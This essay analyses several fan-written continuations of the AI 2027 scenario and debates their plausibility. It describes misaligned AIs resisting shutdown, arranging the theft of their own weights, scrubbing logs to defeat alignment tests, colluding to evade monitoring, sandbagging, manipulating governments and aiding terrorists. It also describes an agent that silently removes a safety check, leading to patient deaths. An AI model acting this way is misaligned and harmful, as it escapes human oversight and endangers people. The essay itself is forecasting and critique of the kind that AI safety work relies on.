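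The commenter later improved the proposal in a discussion of Dev.Errata's *A Possible Future Decentralized AGI Proliferation*, a post about AI spreading beyond anybody's control. Under the new version, American companies would have to test each model before publishing it, and would lose their computers if it was smart enough to spread by itself or help terrorists. This covers the moneymakers, but an equally capable model from a Chinese developer could still start the same wave, because the law would apply only to American companies. Another participant opposed the law because visible rogue AIs might make the public take misalignment seriously. The fork's ending relies on a similar effect, in which constant crises keep governments willing to cooperate.

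### How many rogue AIs the world's chips could run

The number of rogue AIs grows tenfold between November 2026 and April 2027, doubling about every six weeks. At that rate there would be around four million by July, but the fork has only 1.7 million in mid-2027, so growth has already slowed. Ånestrand expects the population to approach a saturation point, where shortages make further growth difficult, and forecasts its size separately.

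The figure of 100,000 copies in November 2026 depends as much on how many copies people launch at the start as on the AIs' own ability to spread. If people launch 10,000 copies in June, the population has to double about every six weeks to reach 100,000 by November, which is the same rate as later in the scenario. If they launch only 100, it has to double every two weeks.

A reader thought the fork underestimated what rogue AIs could do by persuasion. The reader expected that if AIs of roughly human ability could evolve without restriction for a while, many would focus early on building human followings, including cults. Ånestrand replied that he had also expected larger effects at first, but that Agent-2 is so large that there could never be more than a few million rogue copies. He agreed that some might seek human followers and said the idea would be interesting to explore further. He compared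 it to the AI rights movement in his story.

His limit roughly matches other work on the subject. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, in which rogue AIs could grow to the equivalent of millions of people. But the limit depends on how many AIs can share the same hardware, which is probably the least certain input in the forecast.

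Agent-2's weights take up about three terabytes. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), AI 2027's supplement on computing power, measures the world's supply in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Agent-2 takes 37.5 of them. Once loaded, the weights can serve many tasks at once, just as one installation of a chatbot answers many customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that computing power equal to about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The table shows what a million rogue AIs would need, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

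| Rogue AIs sharing one loaded copy | H100s needed for a million | Share of the world total at the end of 2025 | Daily cost per AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 million | 234% | $1,800 |
| 10 | 3.75 million | 23% | $180 |
| 100 | 375,000 | 2.3% | $18 |

This rough calculation leaves out the memory that each task needs for its own text and the many chips that will be added between 2025 and 2027. But these errors are much smaller than the differences between the rows. If every rogue AI needs its own copy of the weights, the fork's population of a million is impossible, or nearly so. If a hundred AIs can share one copy, the chips of 2025 could run more than 40 million of them, and the size of Agent-2 no longer explains why the population stops at a few million. The limit would then be how much computing power the AIs can pay for or steal. At $18 a day, an AI with the skills of a good programmer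 could probably cover its costs.

The AIs would have plenty of hardware to rent. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's total, although Google and Meta owned much of the rest.

Sharing hardware also makes rogue AIs easier to catch. If a million of them shared in groups of a hundred, they would occupy 10,000 clusters, each with about 38 expensive chips and an owner who can see what the chips are doing. In the fork, a cloud company recognises Agent-2 by the enormous amount of memory it uses. Ten thousand sites are a lot to inspect, but governments could probably do it without closing most of the world's data centres. The claim that rogue AIs are too numerous to eliminate is therefore more convincing for the small models of 2026 than for Agent-2.

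Small models could also exceed Ånestrand's limit by a wide margin. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a hundredth as much space as Agent-2 and fits on a single H100. In October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Anthropic got a model of roughly this size to copy itself across a test network of 15 cheap TV boxes, though sceptics still doubted that such AIs could find enough computing power to operate independently. Ånestrand assumes that Agent-2 drives out most weaker AIs because it is better at everything. But where governments are watching the big clusters, a weaker AI that runs almost anywhere might last longer.

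None of this fully answers the reader who asked about followings. A limit on the number of AIs doesn't limit their influence, since one AI can keep up conversations with thousands of people. The rights movement in Ånestrand's own scenario has several human members for every AI, and he had seen the idea of AIs with human followers in the stories he compared. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* the AI recruits cults and criminal gangs, and in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* some people worship the escaped AI as a digital god. Followers could also solve the AIs' hardware problem by renting computers under their own names, which would defeat the identity checks. If he had pursued this, the saturation point might have been much higher.

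### Whether Agent-4 would leave, and what happens if it does

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays put because it expects to design its own successor. Ånestrand's version is consistent with that reasoning, because his Agent-4 escapes only after it learns that a safer AI will replace it, which removes its reason to stay.

So the fork changes whether Agent-4 finds out in time, and doesn't need to change its motives. Ånestrand's version is easier to believe than the Slowdown ending because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project later adopted a similar view in its own fork, where Agent-4 also resists being shut down.

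It's less obvious why anybody notices the escape. Agent-4 plans it carefully, and in two of the four stories that Ånestrand compared, the AI gets away undetected. The plot depends on the discovery, because otherwise the United States and China have no emergency to unite them, and Agent-4 can build Agent-5 undisturbed. The discovery has some plausibility, since governments in Ånestrand's world have been hunting rogue AIs and monitoring computing power for over a year, and OpenBrain, which is about to shut Agent-4 down, is presumably watching it closely. But they were used to AIs no better at hacking than the best humans. If Agent-4 had escaped unnoticed, the story would probably have ended much more like *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

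Once Agent-4 is out, the governments need to finish an aligned superintelligence before Agent-5 becomes too strong to bargain with. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is considerably smaller than Agent-4, so if Agent-4 builds it, the rogues can run more copies on the same stolen or rented chips. The timing isn't absurd by the standards of the Slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has an aligned AI by January 2028. But OpenBrain does that with Agent-4 switched off and with half of the world's computing power. In the fork, two rival governments have to agree on a joint design during a pandemic, while a superhuman hacker is at large. Ånestrand had written in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* that being better prepared doesn't really help against superintelligence unless somebody has solved alignment and enforced the solution. His happy ending assumes that the governments do both in a few months.

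The secure hardware is also doubtful. New chips that block unauthorised use don't secure the old ones, and Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Governments would have to find most of the old chips and modify or remove them while Agent-4 tried to keep its share, and a few months seems very short for that.

Dev.Errata agreed with Ånestrand about the early stages, in which AIs spread beyond control, but doubted that the world would then unite behind one aligned superintelligence. In Dev.Errata's version, the chaos is permanent. Societies stop trying to suppress hostile AIs and concentrate on surviving daily attacks, and those that last resemble highly fortified bunkers. Technology also advances more slowly, with no AGI before 2030 and systems spreading widely only in the mid-to-late 2030s. Governments have years to prepare but still fail to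 contain AI, whereas in Ånestrand's version they succeed within months of a worst-case escape.

A commenter on Dev.Errata's post questioned whether any balance of power inside one solar system could last, because someone with a powerful enough AI, or a misaligned AI acting for itself, might eventually find a way to blow up the sun after leaving for another star. The objection also applies to the settlement with Agent-5 in Ånestrand's fork, although the comment wasn't about that fork. The settlement depends on both sides having too much to lose from a war, and a side that had already moved far enough away would have much less to lose.

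## A fork in which several companies race and the AI resists shutdown

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Steven Veld wrote the fork in the MATS programme in early 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in choosing the events and consider them at least plausible. Since they also helped write the original Slowdown ending, the fork is partly their second attempt at it. The fork ends with three AIs dividing up space and leaving a quarter of it to humans.

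Veld also acknowledges three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027, the US government handles the crisis somewhat more competently, and the AIs' powers of persuasion matter more. He keeps the original dates to limit the number of changes.

### One leading company or several

Max Harms of MIRI had objected in April 2025 to OpenBrain's dominance in the scenario. He thought the leading companies were close together and would stay that way, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. The AI Futures Project answered that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that AI research would speed up so much that even a small lead would become a big gap in ability.

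The multipliers in AI 2027 illustrate the project's point. When Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic research, a month's lead is worth three months of ordinary work. When Agent-4 multiplies the pace by 50, a month's lead is worth about four years. Harms could reply that leaks also become more valuable as the gap grows, since one borrowed idea might save a rival years of work. The disagreement is about how well companies in a fast race can keep secrets.

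Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He told Harms that the project's tabletop exercises already treat the companies separately, and that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he'd realised. He still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, because he regards a lead of a couple of months as normal and expected a close race to return to that.

Veld assumes that the competition for the lead among several companies at the beginning of 2026 continues. But his story partly supports the original team's view, since OpenBrain's two rivals fall further behind it during the summer of 2027. Their main effect is to give the United States three different AIs to choose from.

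| Company | Main AI in autumn 2027 | How its AIs reason | Computing power spent on safety in summer 2027 | The AI's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Agent-4 | Neuralese from Agent-3 onwards | 3% | Misaligned, and it works against its makers |
| NeuroMorph | Neuro-3 | Neuralese from Neuro-2 onwards | 4%, later 9% | Uncertain |
| Elaris Labs | Elara-3 | Readable text at first, neuralese from Elara-3 onwards | 7% | Aligned, or nearly so |

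Elaris is the careful one because its business depends on a reputation for reliability. When it first tries neuralese, it can no longer easily catch reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in ways its developers didn't intend, so it goes back to readable reasoning. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog wanted Veld to name real companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each behave differently in the lead. This is a good suggestion because the scenario depends heavily on one of the three companies having Elaris's character, which is hard to check when the names are invented.

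Veld expects a close race to have three main effects. Companies are less willing to slow down, they release powerful models sooner because they need the money, and the world gets a wider variety of AIs. He gives the first effect little weight because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027 and could hardly spend much less. Most of the plot follows from the other two effects.

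The variety can help or harm. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of aligning its AI, independently of the others. With three companies instead of one, the chance that at least one AI is aligned rises from 20% to 49%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 80% to 99%. A world with both kinds therefore becomes more likely, and the outcome depends on which kind wins. The companies aren't really independent, though. In Veld's story, Elaris succeeds by using NeuroMorph's research.

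### Four deaths in a hospital

In May and June 2027, the American companies release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. A hospital network has Neuro-2 update the software behind its automatic medicine dispensers. To make the code faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers. As a result, some patients get extra doses when the system is busy, and four people in intensive care die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose and had not reported it.

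Unemployment has already turned people against AI, and the deaths set off protests in several states. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph discovers that its models seemed to cheat less in training mainly because they had become better at hiding it. It more than doubles its spending on safety and has particular success with deception probes. Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the bad behaviour that had deterred the company before.

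One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thought it would take about 10,000 deaths, not four, to change the politics, and that the public would then demand an end to AI and show no interest in alignment. Veld replied that job losses and wider experience of powerful models also help change the public mood in his story, and that the most drastic measures come from the White House, which hears directly from the military and the intelligence agencies. But he also put a lot of probability on an inadequate or misguided response. The objection weakens the plot less than it seems to, because NeuroMorph would probably investigate four deaths even if the public didn't care, and the alignment of Elara-3 depends on the research that follows.

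Another reader thought the hospital case showed an AI being sloppy, and saw no reason to expect it to develop private ambitions or seek power. Veld didn't answer this directly, but he told someone else that having more power and no opponents is useful for almost any goal, so an AI whose goals differ even slightly from ours would have reason to seek both. That explains what Agent-4 does once it has long-term goals, but not how it acquires them when Neuro-2, also misaligned, only repeats what earned it rewards in training. The fork takes Agent-4's acquisition of long-term goals from AI 2027, and a reader who rejects that step has little reason to accept anything that happens after September.

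### Agent-4 arranges its own theft

Agent-4's resistance answers an objection that Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, raised soon after AI 2027 came out. According to the AI Futures Project, he asked why Agent-4 did nothing when OpenBrain's researchers caught it and locked the shared memory. Agent-4 knew the methods for detecting misalignment, and it could read the company's network traffic as part of its security work.

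Kokotajlo had thought of this objection himself and decided not to change the story, for four reasons. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get its way. If it were good enough, the result would be the Race ending, so the objection might only show that the Slowdown ending is less likely. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it could react. Finally, trying to escape earlier would have been extremely risky.

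Wei Dai replied that doing nothing was risky too. He suggested that Agent-4 could hide a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could plausibly deny, or leak embarrassing facts about the people who wanted to stop it. He also doubted that OpenBrain could plan, program and test a lock on the memory without the AI that ran its cybersecurity knowing. Kokotajlo answered that none of this had happened in the project's tabletop exercises, but he agreed that the strategies were plausible and called the objection the best so far.

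Wei Dai made the stronger case in this exchange. The absence of these strategies from the exercises is weak evidence, because the people playing Agent-4 were less capable than the AI they played, and Kokotajlo himself allowed that the players might have lacked imagination. In his comments on the fork, published by the AI Futures Project, he concedes that the Slowdown ending is flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

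Veld's Agent-4 does almost exactly what Wei Dai suggested with the competitor. In September 2027 it expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and considers copying itself out of the building. That would leave it with few computers, no powerful allies, and no excuse if somebody noticed. But Chinese hackers regularly try to steal OpenBrain's weights, and Agent-4 helps guard them, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. OpenBrain still locks the shared memory in October, but by then Agent-4 is also running in China. Nobody detects the theft, whereas in Ånestrand's fork people discover Agent-4's escape at once.

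The stolen copy of Agent-4 ends up with Deep-1, which DeepCent built from the stolen Agent-2. Deep-1 already does most of the work at DeepCent and is also misaligned. It evades the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to cooperate. The two AIs mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's research so that neither can do without the other. Agent-4 teaches Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

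A reader asked why Deep-1 would risk merging with a much smarter AI that might seize control of the merged group, when it could have studied Agent-4's weights or put a few copies to work without trusting them. Veld answered on the AI Futures Project's blog that the weights would be hard to decipher, that importing large parts of them might change Deep-1's own goals, and that copies of Agent-4 would notice what they were being used for and deliberately work badly. Agent-4 can insist on full cooperation because it has other places to go. Deep-1 expects to lose to an American AI if it does nothing, and it believes it could persuade DeepCent's staff to switch off a troublesome American model. Veld admitted that a slower, more cautious merger would have been more rational, and that he had made the merger abrupt partly to keep the story short.

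### The two AIs test each other

On 10 October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in AI 2027. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which had already discussed a merger, now merge, and Elara-3 becomes their only flagship model. (Someone on the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether such a merger would break antitrust law. The problem doesn't come up in the story, though a frightened government would presumably allow the merger.) The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment.

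The Department of Energy runs several copies of both AIs, cut off from their other copies so that they can't coordinate. Over a week, the AIs run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to design. They decode each other's neuralese memories, watch each other work on real tasks, and search each other's internal activity for signs of deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against humans. But the human scientists get an ambiguous result, because Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs and points out everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done.

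They do agree that a model with hostile goals could probably protect those goals from further training, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new one differently. The President decides that he can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not" misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls. One reader thought that any American government would secretly keep Agent-4 for cyberattacks rather than destroy such a weapon.

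Veld believes that an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest because it is telling the truth, while false stories eventually show inconsistencies. It can also expect help from humans once they work out which AI to trust. Misaligned AIs have other advantages, because they can break laws without asking permission and concentrate on fields where attack is easier than defence. In October, telling the truth is barely enough. The procedure also needs at least one honest tester. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the two AIs might have vouched for each other, much as Deep-1 protects Agent-4 in China at the same time.

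There, the scientists read the published American results with Deep-1's help, and Deep-1 steers them towards the view that the United States rejected Agent-4 for refusing to serve American ambitions. They still worry about sabotage, and Deep-2 is now nearly as good as Agent-4, so DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies around the world.

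### Rival offers to the rest of the world

The United States is now behind China for the first time and does not know why. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3. Elaris spends 20% of its computing power on alignment and control. Unlike in the Slowdown ending, a replacement for Agent-4 already exists, which is probably the biggest practical benefit of having several companies.

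On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights wherever it can and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It says that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that the leaders have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust America even less, because America is about to build a superintelligence and turn every other country into a client state. It promises to help them catch up if they run it on their own computers, and says they can switch it off whenever they like. It tells leaders who might be tempted that it can also help them personally.

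The United States threatens to restrict trade with any country that hosts Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also makes a generous counter-offer, under which the countries that accept share 15% of its AI computing power and get access to the most powerful version of Elara-3. In return, they let American inspectors search their large data centres for signs of Agent-4. Foreign inspectors may also visit American data centres, and the closest allies get votes on some of the Oversight Committee's most important decisions.

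Over a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. The offer is less attractive than it looks. If the United States has 60% of the world's AI computing power, for example, the 15% on offer is 9% of the world total. Dozens of countries have to share that amount, which is less than DeepCent has by itself in AI 2027. The offer also includes no promise of access to later models. Agent-4 offers something a country can run at home, even if it is lying about who would be in control.

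Agent-4 makes itself more necessary by helping hackers, terrorists and organised crime, then helping its host countries' police fight them. As tension with the United States rises, some governments let it aim their drones and missiles. In other countries it hacks the military's software. Deep-2 gains similar access in China, but neither AI gets into any country's nuclear command systems. Agent-4 also starts making viruses with terrorists.

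A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog expected countries to attack chip factories at this point. Veld thought countries would prefer cyberattacks that burn out chips, since bombing would provoke a much stronger reaction. In a longer draft, he had estimated that sabotage would slow AI progress by about 10%. The reader thought the slowdown could be considerably larger, because power supplies and employees are targets too.

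### Three AIs divide up space

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it will keep attacking until the United States stops developing AI, and Russia and China warn that they might respond with nuclear weapons if it continues. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to ignore them. Elara-3 advises against this because many of the threats originate with AIs that don't fear retaliation the way humans do. The United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

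Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a world war that would leave humans unable to resist them. When it doesn't come, they secretly contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 would also keep Earth. Deep-2's share is larger than Agent-4's because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

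These shares are strange, because the United States would probably win a war. In late November the two AIs gave themselves only a 10% chance of taking over. The AI Futures Project's fork describes them as closer to risk-neutral than most humans. A fully risk-neutral AI would value a 10% chance of all of space as highly as a certain 10% of it, so it should prefer any larger guaranteed share to fighting.

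On the same odds, the American side has a 90% chance of keeping everything. To prefer the deal, it has to value a quarter of space at least 90% as highly as the whole, or 45% if winning the war would still destroy half of what it cares about. Many people probably would, since a quarter of the universe is more than they can imagine using, and a war would kill people now alive. But this only explains why Elara-3 would accept 25% if it couldn't get more. Agent-4 and Deep-2 should have settled for far less than 75%. Veld says they ask for more than is fair because they know that Elara-3 hates conflict and avoids risk, but a good negotiator would also know how weak their position was.

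Elara-3 might overestimate its opponents' chances of winning. A reader pointed out that they would have to prove their strength to Elara-3, although they had been hiding their weapons. Veld replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that they would lose little by revealing the weapons, because without a deal they would attack at once and leave no time to prepare a defence. That makes the threat more credible but doesn't raise their 10% chance of winning.

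Each side also needs assurance that the other will keep its promises. Until December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 could count on each other's cooperation because neither could take over alone. They can't count on Elara-3 in the same way, since it could become superintelligent and then ignore the agreement. So the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce a public treaty on AI development and, secretly, the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two tell their governments only about the treaty.

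Another reader objected that the story never explains what "cooperation" and "ownership" mean for AIs, or how resources pass from the companies that own them to the AIs themselves. A different reader replied that owning something has always meant being able to decide how it is used and stop others from using it. On this view, an AI takes over resources when it has enough military power behind it to keep others away, and Consensus-1's robots then enforce everyone's share. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the whole settlement depend on Consensus-1. The AIs aren't entirely sure that they have given it the goals they intended. Each of them also has a motive to secretly build in an advantage for itself, as Agent-4 planned to do with Agent-5 in AI 2027, and the most capable designer would have the best chance of doing so undetected.

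### What the treaty costs

Consensus-1 can enforce the treaty only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and that requires new chips that can't run anything else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, countries need a ban that inspectors can check visually. At the start of 2028, the countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train new models on them.

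Only 13% of the world's AI computing power had been serving users, so the remaining 10% could in principle meet about three-quarters of the earlier demand. In practice it would meet less, because the largest models run on many chips at once and would run less well without the fast cables. AI companies ration their services and withdraw their most expensive models. The economy is in disarray, and some people fear a complete collapse. Governments discuss pulling out, but all three AIs urge them to stay.

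The treaty also requires intrusive surveillance. Intelligence agencies have to look for secret laboratories and data centres, and they hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the world total. Even 5% would equal half of all legal computing power, and its cables would be intact. In AI 2027, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace with 10% of the world total, so a cheater with a few percent might still make useful progress.

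During 2028, large data centres get tamper-resistant devices that show whether anyone is training a model, so the fast cables can go back in. The first of the new chips arrive by spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban. Veld notes in the AI Futures Project's fork that these checks work only because people had already invested in the technology.

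Most governments sign without knowing about the division of space. According to Veld, they sign because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs are far better at persuasion than governments are at resisting it, and because the alternatives are war or helplessness against an American superintelligence. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed all their human hosts. Elara-3 counts as aligned because it serves America, and a reader outside the United States might not find this ending much better than the one Agent-4 warned about.

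### Whether the ending depends on the smaller changes

Veld's ending depends on all three of his smaller changes. If alignment is as hard as in AI 2027, Elara-3 is probably misaligned too. Nobody at the negotiations would then represent humans, and the result would resemble the Race ending. Veld says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the project's members. One reader, who was more pessimistic than most of them, doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned.

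The government's competence matters at nearly every step from October onwards. The President has to act on an ambiguous test, choose the right company to receive OpenBrain's computing power, and hold back after the Iranian attack. The fork's main changes explain some of this competence, since the early release of powerful models alerts the government, and from November it can ask Elara-3 for advice. Veld thinks good judgement spreads because a government with an honest adviser makes better decisions, while those that listen to Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse ones. But the President orders the shutdown before he has much reason to trust Elara-3, so the fork assumes he is competent enough to make that decision.

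Agent-4 uses persuasion to win over its host countries, which give it most of its bargaining power. It also uses persuasion to mislead the Chinese scientists and help get the treaty signed. This heavy reliance on persuasion departs from the base scenario. The AI Futures Project had said that it tried not to make AI 2027 depend too heavily on manipulation and that its overall forecast wouldn't change if AIs were bad at it. If Agent-4 were only as persuasive as a good diplomat, some countries might still want it, because their fear of America is partly justified. But a dozen governments would be unlikely to adopt a foreign AI within weeks of an official American finding that it was probably misaligned.

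Kokotajlo found the sequence of events in the AI Futures Project's fork a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar upheavals happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. Veld acknowledges in the fork's footnotes that the deal could also have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over. He couldn't say which was more likely, and chose the version where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out.

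He was also surprised at how much his ending resembled the Slowdown ending, which also has a secret deal between AIs. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He didn't know whether this reflected something about the world or only the limits of his imagination, since he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

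## Forks that change the outcome between the United States and China

China doesn't win in any of the three forks described so far. In Yitz's fork, it has a slight edge after invading Taiwan, but the story stops before anyone builds superhuman AI. Ånestrand's fork ends with the world split into two balanced halves. In the AI Futures Project's fork, the Chinese AI gets half of space, but the Chinese government gets nothing. There seems to be no similarly detailed fork in which China reaches superintelligence first. The closest are a critique that suggests alternative endings, an outline in which a war over Taiwan erases much of America's lead, and a few scenarios that don't build on AI 2027.

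### What AI 2027 assumes about China

In AI 2027, China gets its 12% of the world's AI computing power by smuggling Taiwanese chips, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalise AI research. Companies share their algorithms, data and chips with a group led by DeepCent. The group has about half of China's AI computing power at first and almost all of it by August 2027. This concentration is why DeepCent can have half as much computing power as OpenBrain, although American companies together hold 70% of the world's total.

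Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal a model's weights, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. China's leaders could take Agent-1 at once, but they wait for the better Agent-2. By August 2027 the Americans have caught the last Chinese spy, so DeepCent must train its own models. Its AIs multiply the pace of research by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. China asks about an arms control treaty, without success. The officials who want to move against Taiwan have a strong motive, since TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

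### The bargain in the Race ending

By early 2028 DeepCent has a mildly superhuman AI, DeepCent-2. It alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military about the other side's new weapons, and both militaries respond by giving their AI more control. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it.

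The AI Futures Project describes how such a deal could work without trust. Anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align it to a treaty. Each side then moves its chips to the treaty-aligned AI while the other watches. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its chips have switched, it has to fight all of its opponent's machines and 30% of its own. Secret data centres are also risky, because the new AI will search for them.

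This protects both sides while they switch over, but it doesn't protect DeepCent-2 if Agent-5, the better designer, has hidden an advantage for itself in Consensus-1. The AI Futures Project notes that the Chinese AI's goals also shape the world after the takeover, but leaves out the details because they didn't seem important. They aren't important for humans, because almost everyone in both countries is dead by then.

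### Gatlen's doubts about the bargain

In the forum post *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen broadly accepts the scenario's technical timeline, perhaps stretched by one to three years, but doubts that the AIs would trust their successors or each other. The post's many probabilities, some given to a tenth of a percent, are intuitive guesses.

The doubts start with Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs in about a month. Gatlen gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of learning to align a successor well enough in that time, and a 21.3% chance of believing that it has. If Agent-4 always recognises a real success, it is wrong about two-thirds of the time when it is confident. If it isn't confident, it has a reason to deliberately work badly to delay its own replacement. Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of at least three months at 58.2% in that case, or about 46% overall.

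If Agent-4 stalled for three months, China could take the lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee votes. But DeepCent's AI would have the same reason to stall, so both countries might slow down without knowing why. Gatlen doesn't work through these possibilities, and expects Agent-4 to give in once a rival such as DeepCent threatens to overtake it.

Another problem with the bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI is that DeepCent's AI, the weaker of the two, can't check whether Agent-5 is designing their successor honestly. Gatlen compares this to the economists' "lemon problem", in which buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one offer too little for either. DeepCent's AI would want extra compensation for the risk of being cheated, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. The work could also take so long that humans become suspicious or somebody builds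 a better model.

Gatlen's other main objection is about value distillation, the post's term for extracting an AI's values and putting them into another system. An AI's values are spread through its whole network, and nobody knows how to do this. Gatlen is 90.1% sure that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its own values with over 99% accuracy. Gatlen also suggests, only as an aid to intuition, that the difficulty might grow exponentially with model size.

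Value distillation is probably the weaker objection. The AIs in the Race ending reach a deal in early 2028 and replace themselves in 2029, so they may have more than a year for the distillation. Agent-5 is also an unusually easy case because Agent-4 has rewritten much of its network as readable code and given it a single goal. Consensus-1 could have a duty to protect certain parties without containing a copy of everything they value. The AI Futures Project allows for this by suggesting a successor that only has to obey a treaty. But the weaker AI would still have to check that the successor obeys it, and Gatlen's first objection applies fully to that check.

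### A lottery instead of a joint successor

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a kind of Russian roulette. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of DeepCent's AI winning. They could instead agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent's AI and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. Each would double its chance of winning, and neither would have to merge its values with the other's.

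| Outcome | Fight | Gatlen's lottery | Lottery that shares the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 wins | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| DeepCent's AI wins | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If each AI cares only about winning, any lottery that gives Agent-5 between a 40% and a 90% chance of winning is better for both than fighting. Gatlen's version keeps the fight's four-to-one odds. But the AIs could still haggle over the odds. DeepCent's AI could argue that avoiding the fight takes both of them, so they should equally split the 50 percentage points they save, as in the last column.

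Agent-5 would negotiate with DeepCent's weaker AI only if that AI could hurt it, for example by getting China to bomb American data centres or convincing the world to shut both AIs down. Gatlen estimates a 69.9% chance that DeepCent's AI would have enough influence to make a deal better than competing, if negotiating itself had no downside.

Enforcement is the biggest difficulty, as Gatlen acknowledges. Both AIs want the lottery before the draw, but the loser then faces certain deletion. Agent-5 would still have a 40% chance if it fought, and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, so whichever loses would do better to break its promise. The lottery is harder to enforce than the Race ending's bargain, in which both sides give up their chips together. A neutral AI could carry out the deletion, but then the two sides would have to build a successor they both trust, which is what the lottery was meant to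 avoid.

The post is an argument with alternative endings rather than a fork, since it has no branch point and no story. Gatlen calls it an unorganised collection of ideas. One of its smaller suggestions would make a good fork. It suggests that China might save its spies for Agent-4 or Agent-5 instead of wasting them on an early model, because openly available models are only about a year behind the best ones. Agent-4 is also stolen in Veld's fork, but there the AI arranges the theft for its own reasons.

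### Taiwan and a Chinese victory

*AI 202X*, another forum post, describes in the most detail how China might catch up. It keeps OpenBrain and DeepCent but calls OpenBrain's AIs Angel-1 through Angel-5. In its scenario, tariffs may push the United States into recession in 2025, and Chinese researchers may leave the country for DeepCent. China may then invade Taiwan, which would cut chip production for the United States to about an eighteenth of its previous level.

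China would lose its Taiwanese chips too, so the effect on the race depends on how many it was using. *AI 202X* estimates how far China would trail the United States in reaching transformative AI if China invaded Taiwan in March 2026 and still stole Agent-2. Its two sets of results, labelled anti-compute and pro-compute, presumably differ in how much they assume progress depends on computing power.

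| Share of China's chips from abroad | Gap, anti-compute | Gap, pro-compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | Almost none |
| 50% | About 3 months | 4 months |
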